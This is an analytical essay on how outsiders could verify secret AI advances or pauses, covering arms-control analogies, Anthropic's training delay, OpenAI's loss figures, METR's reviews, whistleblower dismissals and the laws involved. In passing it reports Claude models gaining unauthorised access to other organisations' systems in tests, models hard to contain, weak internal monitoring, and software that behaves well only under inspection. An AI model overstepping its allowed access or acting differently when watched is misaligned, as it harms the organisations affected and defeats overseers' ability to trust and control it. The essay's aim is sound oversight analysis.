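The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which gave inspectors something simple to look for. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles with the dimensions of each type, so inspectors could check a missile against the listed figures. A missile's size and fuel limit how far it can fly, so its owner cannot quickly turn a short-range missile into a long-range one. Because the treaty banned the whole class, a single hidden missile would have been a violation. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under rules that let each side watch the other.

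Suppose governments agreed that a person must approve every strike by an armed drone. Two drones could look identical and carry identical computers even if only one waited for approval. The difference might be a single setting, which an operator could change on a thousand drones at once after the inspectors had left.

Inspectors would need to examine the software itself. They would have to obtain the version the military really uses, test it, check that every drone had the same version, and start again after each update. Comparing versions is the easy part, because running each file through a hash function would reveal even a tiny change, though not how the software behaves.

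Testing gives only limited reassurance about how military software will behave. If software passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses under similar conditions. But conditions in battle may be very different, and a dishonest government could design the software to behave well during an inspection. A modern AI model's behaviour also depends on the instructions, data and tools that operators give it. An outsider who has thoroughly tested the commercial version of a model may know little about a military version that the developer has trained to refuse less often.

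Showing a rival the software could also teach the rival how to defeat the weapon, so the trade-off between openness and security would be especially severe. A jointly verified data centre might reduce that risk, but it would not establish which software is in the field.

Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules that their methods might help verify. They also warn that passing a technical test does not show that the test serves its political purpose. A limit on the number of armed drones, or on the amount of computing used for training, would be much closer to the INF Treaty because inspectors could count the drones or measure the computing. But such a limit would apply equally to careful and reckless software.

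### The case for doubt

Some of the strongest arguments against verification come from people who want governments to restrict AI. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the development of superintelligence, but concludes that small research clusters are effectively undetectable. Koopmanschap and Barten, who consider hardware controls promising, find that the search for hidden chips fails first as sites get smaller. These findings are more credible because they weaken the case for restrictions these researchers want.

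Detection is also likely to get harder, because as researchers improve their methods, they can train an equally capable model with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a task that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in a little over three years and 1,000 in under seven, even if chips did not improve. Satellites could probably find a cluster of 100,000 chips, but probably not one of 1,000.

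Supporters of verification reasonably reply that inspectors do not need to find every chip. As with "adequate" verification of nuclear treaties, they only need to catch violations large enough to matter. If a country needed 100,000 chips to gain a dangerous lead, missing a cluster of 1,000 would not matter much. Governments could also track new chips from the factory onwards, so that a hidden stock would gradually become outdated. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies make the chips. The Shenzhen prototype suggests that this advantage may not last, although the Chinese government aims to make working chips with it by 2028, and people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

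The reply works better for large training runs than for research or military software. It also depends on knowing how much computing is dangerous, and that figure keeps changing. An agreement would need regular revisions, and each reduction in the computing limit would require more intrusive inspections.

Other critics worry that inspectors would misuse their powers. A system that monitors every large data centre could help a government spy on companies or suppress rivals. To reduce this risk, Baker and colleagues recommend limiting checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any action the system makes possible, such as shutting chips down. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has tried them between hostile states.

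A false accusation could also be dangerous. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to a CNN report described in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). A ship can be stopped and searched, but a government falsely accused of running a secret AI project would have no quick way to disprove the claim, because it would have to show that none of its data centres was doing the work.

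## Private AI developers: announced pauses and undisclosed models

Companies own the largest known AI data centres and make little effort to hide the buildings, but they keep the work inside secret, including which models they are training, how capable those models are and when a training run starts or stops. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, disclosed a good deal about that work, but outsiders could check only a small part of what they said.

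### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend.

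The delay applied to a single training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable". He added in a footnote that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) describes several other changes Anthropic made.

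| Activity at Anthropic | What changed | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the next model | Put off until January, or later if safety work falls short | Nothing directly |
| General release of new frontier models | On hold until filters against misuse improve | Whether a new model goes on sale |
| Using a new frontier model to help build its successors | A trial wait of 14 days after training | Nothing directly |
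| Staffing | More than 100 people moving to safety and security work | Perhaps some job titles and publications |
| Smaller-scale research | No pause | Whatever Anthropic publishes |

To confirm the delay, an outsider would need to know when the run would otherwise have begun. Amodei's paragraph about the delay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), gives two months and the reasons but no day, data centre or amount of computing. A commenter there asked whether the announcement was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using its chips for the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. The chips would use about the same amount of power in either case.

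A long gap between releases would not help verify the delay, since Anthropic has put releases on hold for a separate reason. The most useful public clue might be a model released too soon to fit the delay. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs last three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. A much larger Anthropic model in February 2027 would therefore be hard to reconcile with a run that began in January. A later release could happen whether or not the delay was real.

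There are still good reasons to believe Amodei. Many employees must know whether a big training run has started, so a false announcement would risk a damaging leak to gain a few weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have "employee-like access". They could check the training schedule if their access extends that far. The company had also listed its shares on 19 November, which gives it legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors.

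Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so the announcement did not obviously cost the company money. Shares can rise for many reasons, but this rise weakens the argument that no company would announce such a delay unless it were real.

#### How much difference it makes

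Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much this would affect when dangerous capabilities arrive and got a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

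Both can be right, because a delay can put a company six weeks behind its competitors without setting its research back by as much. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the run is delayed, then use the improvements when it starts. On the AI Futures Project's figures, dangerous capabilities would arrive later by only about 5–7% of the length of the delay.

The group expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the model predicts a median delay of about two weeks before that research was fully automated. Automation of nearly all white-collar work would come about four weeks later than it otherwise would. These are rough forecasts from a group that wants a much longer halt. The wait is also harder to verify than the training delay, since an outsider would need to know which model each researcher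 was using on a given day.

### Reports of stronger models

Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release the strongest models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

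Other claims about undisclosed progress came with more data. Several involve METR, a nonprofit in California that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Both companies have far stronger models that are hard to control | Anonymous employees |
| OpenAI's pretraining has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 | OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which METR analysed |
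| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier | Internal data and staff interviews that METR saw |
| New safety requirements could slow OpenAI's releases | Company statement |
| Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run | Company statement |

Developers' own disclosures show that unreleased models exist, so confirming this doesn't require anonymous employees. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on them and identifies one only as "Model 2". OpenAI included an unnamed internal model in its own figures.

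It is much harder to judge whether these models are "far more powerful". Employees are well placed to know, but readers cannot tell which tests the sources had seen or whether they were repeating one another. In reply, OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back. Both replies would also fit models only slightly better than the public ones.

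One set of figures suggests a small gap, at least at an earlier date. In early November, METR published a graph that included some unnamed Anthropic models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) notes that two of them share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6–1.7 points on a capability index. That is about three weeks of progress at the graph's trend. But the graph may not include the models that worried the employees Axios spoke to.

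Some public evidence supports the claim about containment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but somebody had connected the test to the internet by mistake. dprkay also links to an OpenAI report on a breach of its research infrastructure during an evaluation in July. These incidents make the employees' worries more plausible, although a model that uses a connection left open by accident has not broken out of a secure test.

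Published results are better evidence of what an unreleased model can do. In October, Anthropic's internal version of Claude traced the seeds of the NSA's curves, and anyone can check the answer by recomputing it. A result like this establishes only a minimum for the model's ability.

### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November OpenAI published a measure of its pretraining progress going back to GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss over a text of *n* tokens is:

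*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on. Better predictions give a lower loss. Perplexity expresses the same measure as *e* raised to the power *L*. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

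In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14% a year.

Outsiders rarely get a dated series of measurements like this for a secret advance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the series gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". But outsiders can check only METR's arithmetic. OpenAI made the measurements itself, on text from its own code, and does not release the models' weights. OpenAI has a reason not to publish the test text, because a model trained on it would score too well.

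The figures also leave out much of what makes a model capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. A company could therefore show a flat loss curve during a supposed pause while its models kept getting much better.

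Mowshowitz also relays doubts about the measurements. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and OpenAI may not have corrected for this. That could distort the early part of the curve but would not explain a sudden change in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits its test set is small.

The acceleration may also have a fairly ordinary cause. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the steep fall reflects OpenAI catching up and may not continue. gw presents this as the default explanation, not an established fact, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

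Two broader measures of capability do not show the same sudden change. In a note on 5 December, METR researchers suggested an explanation, which is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. METR called this a hypothesis and said it had reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

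Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), praised loss as a research tool but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Outsiders would also struggle to compare companies, because different ways of dividing text produce different scores.

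### What METR was allowed to see

METR checks AI companies in some of the ways that inspectors check compliance with nuclear treaties, but the companies decide what it may see. In October 2026, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report about misalignment, the danger that a model will act against its developer's intentions. Anthropic had judged the risk of misalignment causing a catastrophe to be low as of July.

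Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This reassurance is short-lived, since developers are working hard to increase those abilities. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the judgement would detect a higher risk, so a finding of low risk was fairly weak evidence.

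The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, including examples that the company withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring and had no way of finding out.

METR's reviewers also had only the internal report to work from. They described their review as "relatively lightweight", and Anthropic had the right to redact it or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording and details of method but none of its conclusions. The criticisms are more credible because Anthropic could have suppressed them. But when a company can veto publication, the public cannot take the absence of a critical review as evidence that reviewers found no problems.

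METR had much better access for a second review, published on 5 November. Anthropic gave it the private report and extensive internal data, and let it interview staff. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Constantin reports that by November Anthropic itself was saying that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

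As part of the same work, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI contributed so much. Public benchmark scores show a similar doubling at OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to explain the change. Anthropic may have made the same improvement to its training a year later. Public scores support METR's finding that progress sped up, but the evidence that AI caused much of the speed-up is mostly inside the company.

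Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. In September, Amodei had promised to embed evaluators such as METR at Anthropic, comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) replied that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

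The two later reviews partly answer this criticism, because METR was willing to contradict Anthropic in public. The point about authority remains unanswered, because Anthropic could end METR's access after a critical report, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor.

The prospect of an outside review can improve a company's own searches. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for incidents of unauthorised access and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed despite the company's complete access to its own records. That set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

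### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

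The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI could have fired the researchers, as it says, for how they shared information, even if they shared it with an evaluator for safety reasons. An outsider would need to see what the three sent, what the rules allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches to judge whether the dismissals were fair.

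The dismissals can make later silence from staff less reassuring, whoever was right. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Suppose, as an invented example, that staff would once have reported a serious hidden problem 60% of the time and would now do so 30% of the time. Someone who thought such a problem 50% likely would once have lowered that estimate to 29% if staff said nothing, but would now lower it only to 41%. Employees did still talk to Axios six weeks later, but anonymously, which makes their claims harder to test than a named researcher's report to METR.

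### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026 the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought their own adoption of those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

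*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation is much better evidence than the companies' word alone, especially if its specialists tested the mathematics themselves. The NSA had already, on 2 December, urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards, which suggests that it took the problem seriously.

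The public knows much less about how serious the weaknesses are. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the weaknesses do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Without the names of the algorithms, independent cryptographers cannot check this claim or work out which systems need replacing first.

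The companies have a strong reason for secrecy, since a published method might help attackers before everyone has switched. If an attack is practical, they could still offer some proof by using it to solve test problems set by outside cryptographers. If it is only theoretical, they could publish a hash of each paper now and the paper itself later, which would at least show that they had not changed the paper in the meantime.

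The evidence about what the government asked for is weaker. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report from early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

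The companies may have refused a pause, accepted one without saying so, or still been discussing it. Restricting access to the findings would be sensible in any of these cases, so the restriction does not show which is true. The NSA's motives are mixed, because a weakness that few people understand could be useful for spying.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If the companies agreed to pause, the pause would be even harder for outsiders to confirm than Anthropic's training delay, because a few mathematicians with access to an existing model could carry on without starting a large training run.

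## What counts as proof for a government and for a company

Investors can sue a company that lies about pausing its research, California can fine it, and the European Union can demand access to its models. A government that tells the same lie usually answers only to its own institutions, unless it has signed a treaty that lets inspectors in. These legal differences affect who has to produce evidence and how much an outsider can conclude from its absence.

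### How governments and inspectors state a finding

The US president must report to Congress by 15 April each year on how well the United States and other countries are keeping their arms-control agreements, according to PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses "violation" for conduct that the US government has determined to be contrary to a binding treaty. It uses "compliance concern" when officials have reason to believe a state may have broken its obligations but are still unsure of the facts or the law.

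Neither term has a probability attached, so a reader cannot tell whether a "concern" means a 20% or a 70% chance. A finding of no violation can also be weaker than it sounds. The report says the available evidence "does not support a conclusion" that Burma broke the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, but adds that the United States is still concerned about Burma's lack of openness over past nuclear work.

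Some findings appear only in secret annexes. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the April 2025 edition did not mention the Chinese nuclear tests that US officials alleged ten months later. Officials may have reached that conclusion later, or they may have put it in an annex. The report also finds that the United States complied with all its obligations, but a rival would be unlikely to accept this self-assessment as proof.

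The IAEA's board of 35 governments, by contrast, can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof that it has diverted uranium to weapons. Under the standard inspection agreement, the board only has to find that the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. The state therefore bears much of the burden of proof, as Iraq did, because it has to supply the records and access the agency needs. The board receives the inspectors' findings through the director general, but its member governments decide by vote. In June 2025 they found Iran in breach of its agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

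### What courts and legislatures can compel

American law requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Congress can also subpoena officials or cut off a programme's money, but it has more trouble punishing officials who defy or mislead it. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute an official for contempt of Congress, and it has generally declined when the president told the official to withhold the evidence. Lying to Congress carries up to five years in prison, but nobody prosecuted James Clapper for his false answer in 2013 about the NSA.

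The US Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in debate, so they can reveal secrets there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee. Few legislators have done the same, partly because their colleagues can expel them or remove them from their committees.

A court's power over secret evidence depends on who needs it. If a defendant in a criminal trial needs a secret document, the judge can make the government either disclose the document or an adequate summary of it, or drop the charge. In a civil suit, the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold the document and still win. An authoritarian state may have no independent court or legislature that could ask for the document.

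### What a false statement costs a company

American companies have no general duty to announce a secret advance. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that investors cannot sue over pure silence under Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud. They can sue over a false statement, or over a half-truth that misleads because of what it leaves out. So a developer can usually say nothing about a powerful new model, but investors may be able to sue if it falsely tells them that it has paused training.

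Investors who sue a company over a statement must prove that it was false and important, that the company knew this or was reckless, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused them a loss. Since 1995 they have also had to set out specific facts that strongly suggest intent before they can demand the company's documents. People suing the NSA faced a similar obstacle, although investors can often get such facts from former employees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, can investigate without a lawsuit and doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money.

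The wording of a pause announcement affects the company's legal risk. The law gives listed companies broad protection for forecasts, such as "We will start in January", if they come with suitable warnings. That protection does not cover claims about the present, such as "We have not started training". Anthropic's announcement of its delay contained both kinds of claim.

If a case survives the early stages, each side can demand relevant emails, documents and sworn testimony from the other, a process called discovery. A company cannot refuse just because something is a trade secret, though a judge may limit who sees it. If a company deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them out of the case, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were damaging to the company. When the government successfully claims state secrets, the court makes no such presumption about the evidence withheld.

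The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, protects the public rather than investors. It bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The law does not mention pauses, but a false claim to have paused for safety reasons would probably fall under the ban.

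Only California's attorney general can sue under the bill's main provisions, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier version set it at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. A hypothetical developer with $50 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

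### Who may look inside a company

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may learn of a dangerous advance that the public cannot see. But they would rely mainly on what the company writes, because the law gives them no right to enter a building or test a model.

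In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend this approach as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but they think California needs a stronger system for checking what companies report. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification and auditors based inside companies. For now, California developers can choose whether to use state-approved auditors (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

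Illinois has gone further. From 2028, its law will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor will check whether the developer is following its own published safety framework, a narrower question than whether its models are safe. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

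New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new state office the power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). There is no federal equivalent. A bill introduced in July would require independent audits nationwide (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A separate draft would block state laws on AI development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

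#### The EU's inspection powers

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand a model's source code and weights, and any level of access the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging so the developer cannot watch what the evaluators do. It can also block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings if the risk is urgent and there is initial evidence of a breach.

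The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. That could be a problem for evaluators such as METR. The experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must protect business secrets, so the public may see only part of the experts' findings.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Inspectors could therefore be unable to examine a secret internal model or a paused training run. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers are already arguing over how far the Act applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other companies' systems. By 6 December the Commission was assessing both companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month,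 according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

#### Employees who report

SB 53 makes it easier for some employees to win a retaliation case. The employee only has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing without the report.

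But this protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but legislators removed them. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that critics wanted stronger safeguards. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not mention journalists or outside evaluators, so it may not protect a researcher who takes concerns to METR.

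The SEC offers whistleblowers protection and pays them 10–30% of what it collects when a case brings in more than $1 million. Government employees can report secret wrongdoing to an inspector general or the intelligence committees, but those who give classified defence information to the press risk years in prison.

### The rules side by side

| Question | Government: secret advance | Government: secret pause | Company: secret advance | Company: secret pause |
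|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove it? | Usually the accuser | The state, if a treaty makes it account for its material; otherwise often nobody | The regulator or investor who alleges a breach | The regulator or investor who says the pause is false |
| What does a false statement cost? | Mostly reputation; prison for lying to Congress is possible but rare | The same, plus possible sanctions if it breaks a treaty | Nothing for most silence; fines and lawsuits for lies | Investor claims, and probably up to $1 million in California |
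| Who may inspect? | Cleared overseers, and treaty inspectors if there are any | The same, if the pause falls within their remit | The European Commission, though perhaps not before release | The same, with the same doubt; Illinois auditors from 2028 if the safety framework covers the pause |
| Who may publish? | The government; legislators in debate | The same; the IAEA can report to its board | The company; regulators within confidentiality rules | The same |

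Companies face more checks on false statements than on hidden progress. A law that punishes a company for falsely claiming to have paused its work, but lets it stay silent about an advance, also gives a cautious company a reason not to announce either one.

### What silence is worth

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company and a closed state project each announce a pause, and an outsider thinks each announcement has an even chance of being true. If the work secretly continued, the chance of a leak within six weeks would be 0.6 at the company and 0.05 in the state project. Let *p* be the outsider's initial belief in the pause and *L* the chance of a leak if the work continued. If nobody leaks false stories, Bayes' rule gives:

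P(paused, given silence) = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *L*)]

That is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 71%, for the company and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95), or 51%, for the state project. Six weeks of silence is therefore fairly good evidence in the company's case but almost useless in the state project's.

Longer silence helps if the chance of a leak stays the same in every six-week period:

| Length of silence | Belief in the company's pause | Belief in the state's pause |
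|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 71% | 51% |
| 12 weeks | 86% | 53% |
| 24 weeks | 98% | 55% |

Two years without a leak from the state project would provide about as much evidence as six weeks without one from the company. Even two years is optimistic, because a team that has kept a secret for a year is probably good at keeping secrets.

The same figures apply to a suspected advance. Six weeks without a leak would lower the probability that it had happened from 50% to 29% at the company, but only to 49% in the state project.

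### Does lawful secrecy lower the standard?

When the law forbids officials to publish evidence, their refusal to do so shouldn't be treated as a sign of lying. But the refusal doesn't make their claims any more likely to be true, so it doesn't justify a lower standard of proof for governments. The NSA's Glomar responses, which neither confirm nor deny that records exist, are refusals of this kind.

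A lower standard can still make sense when waiting for proof is dangerous. Let *F* be the harm from acting on a false claim and *M* the harm from ignoring a true one. Acting does less expected harm when the probability that the claim is true is greater than:

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

If ignoring a real weapons programme would be four times as harmful as ordering an unnecessary inspection, a 20% chance that the programme exists is enough to justify the inspection. If bombing an innocent country would be nine times as harmful as leaving a real programme alone, bombing requires at least a 90% chance that the programme exists. The right standard of proof therefore depends on the proposed response, and is the same whether a government or a company makes the claim.

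Secrecy removes ways to test a claim, so it is not in itself a reason to believe one. Secret evidence can still support a claim if someone independent has examined it, especially someone who has contradicted the government before. The oversight board's report on the NSA's phone records persuaded people partly because the board's members had read the secret files and disagreed with the agency. Secrecy can also make such a check possible, since a source may talk to an independent body only because it promises confidentiality.

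Companies should be held to the same standard as governments. A developer might refuse to publish its training schedule because it is a trade secret, but only an outside check can show that the schedule changed.

### Companies that do classified work

A company working on a secret government project can escape many of the rules that make its other claims easier to test. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. Developers can also redact the documents they publish to protect national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

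The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exclusion applies to private companies as well as public bodies, according to Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24*. A chatbot sold to the public is not exempt just because an army also uses it, but a separate version built only for that army probably is. The boundary is less clear in police and counter-terrorism work because national security and public security are difficult to tell apart, as Verfassungsblog warns.

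Securities law also allows some secrecy. SEC rules keep classified information out of public filings, and a 1977 law allows agency heads, with presidential authority, to exempt companies that cooperate with them from some accounting rules. Neither lets a company lie to investors. But the government can intervene in a private lawsuit and claim state secrets. In 2010 that ended a case against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary accused of helping the CIA fly prisoners to places where they were tortured.

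Employees with security clearances may also be less likely to talk. If moving a project into a classified building cut the chance of a leak within six weeks from 0.6 to 0.15, again an invented figure, six weeks of silence would raise a 50% belief that the project had paused to only 54%. A company that does both commercial and classified work could truthfully say that its commercial training had stopped while a classified team carried on. Outsiders should ask whether a promised pause includes government work. If the company won't answer, they should assume that the promise covers only its commercial work.

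The government customer can check whether a company is keeping its promise, but it may want the work to continue and stay secret. An auditor with a security clearance who reported to someone else would be better placed to check. If the company had promised to pause large training runs, the auditor could add up all its computing, including classified clusters, and publish only whether the total was compatible with the promise. That would reveal little about the secret project. But the auditor would also need access to any government data centre running the company's models, and could still miss research that needs only a few chips.
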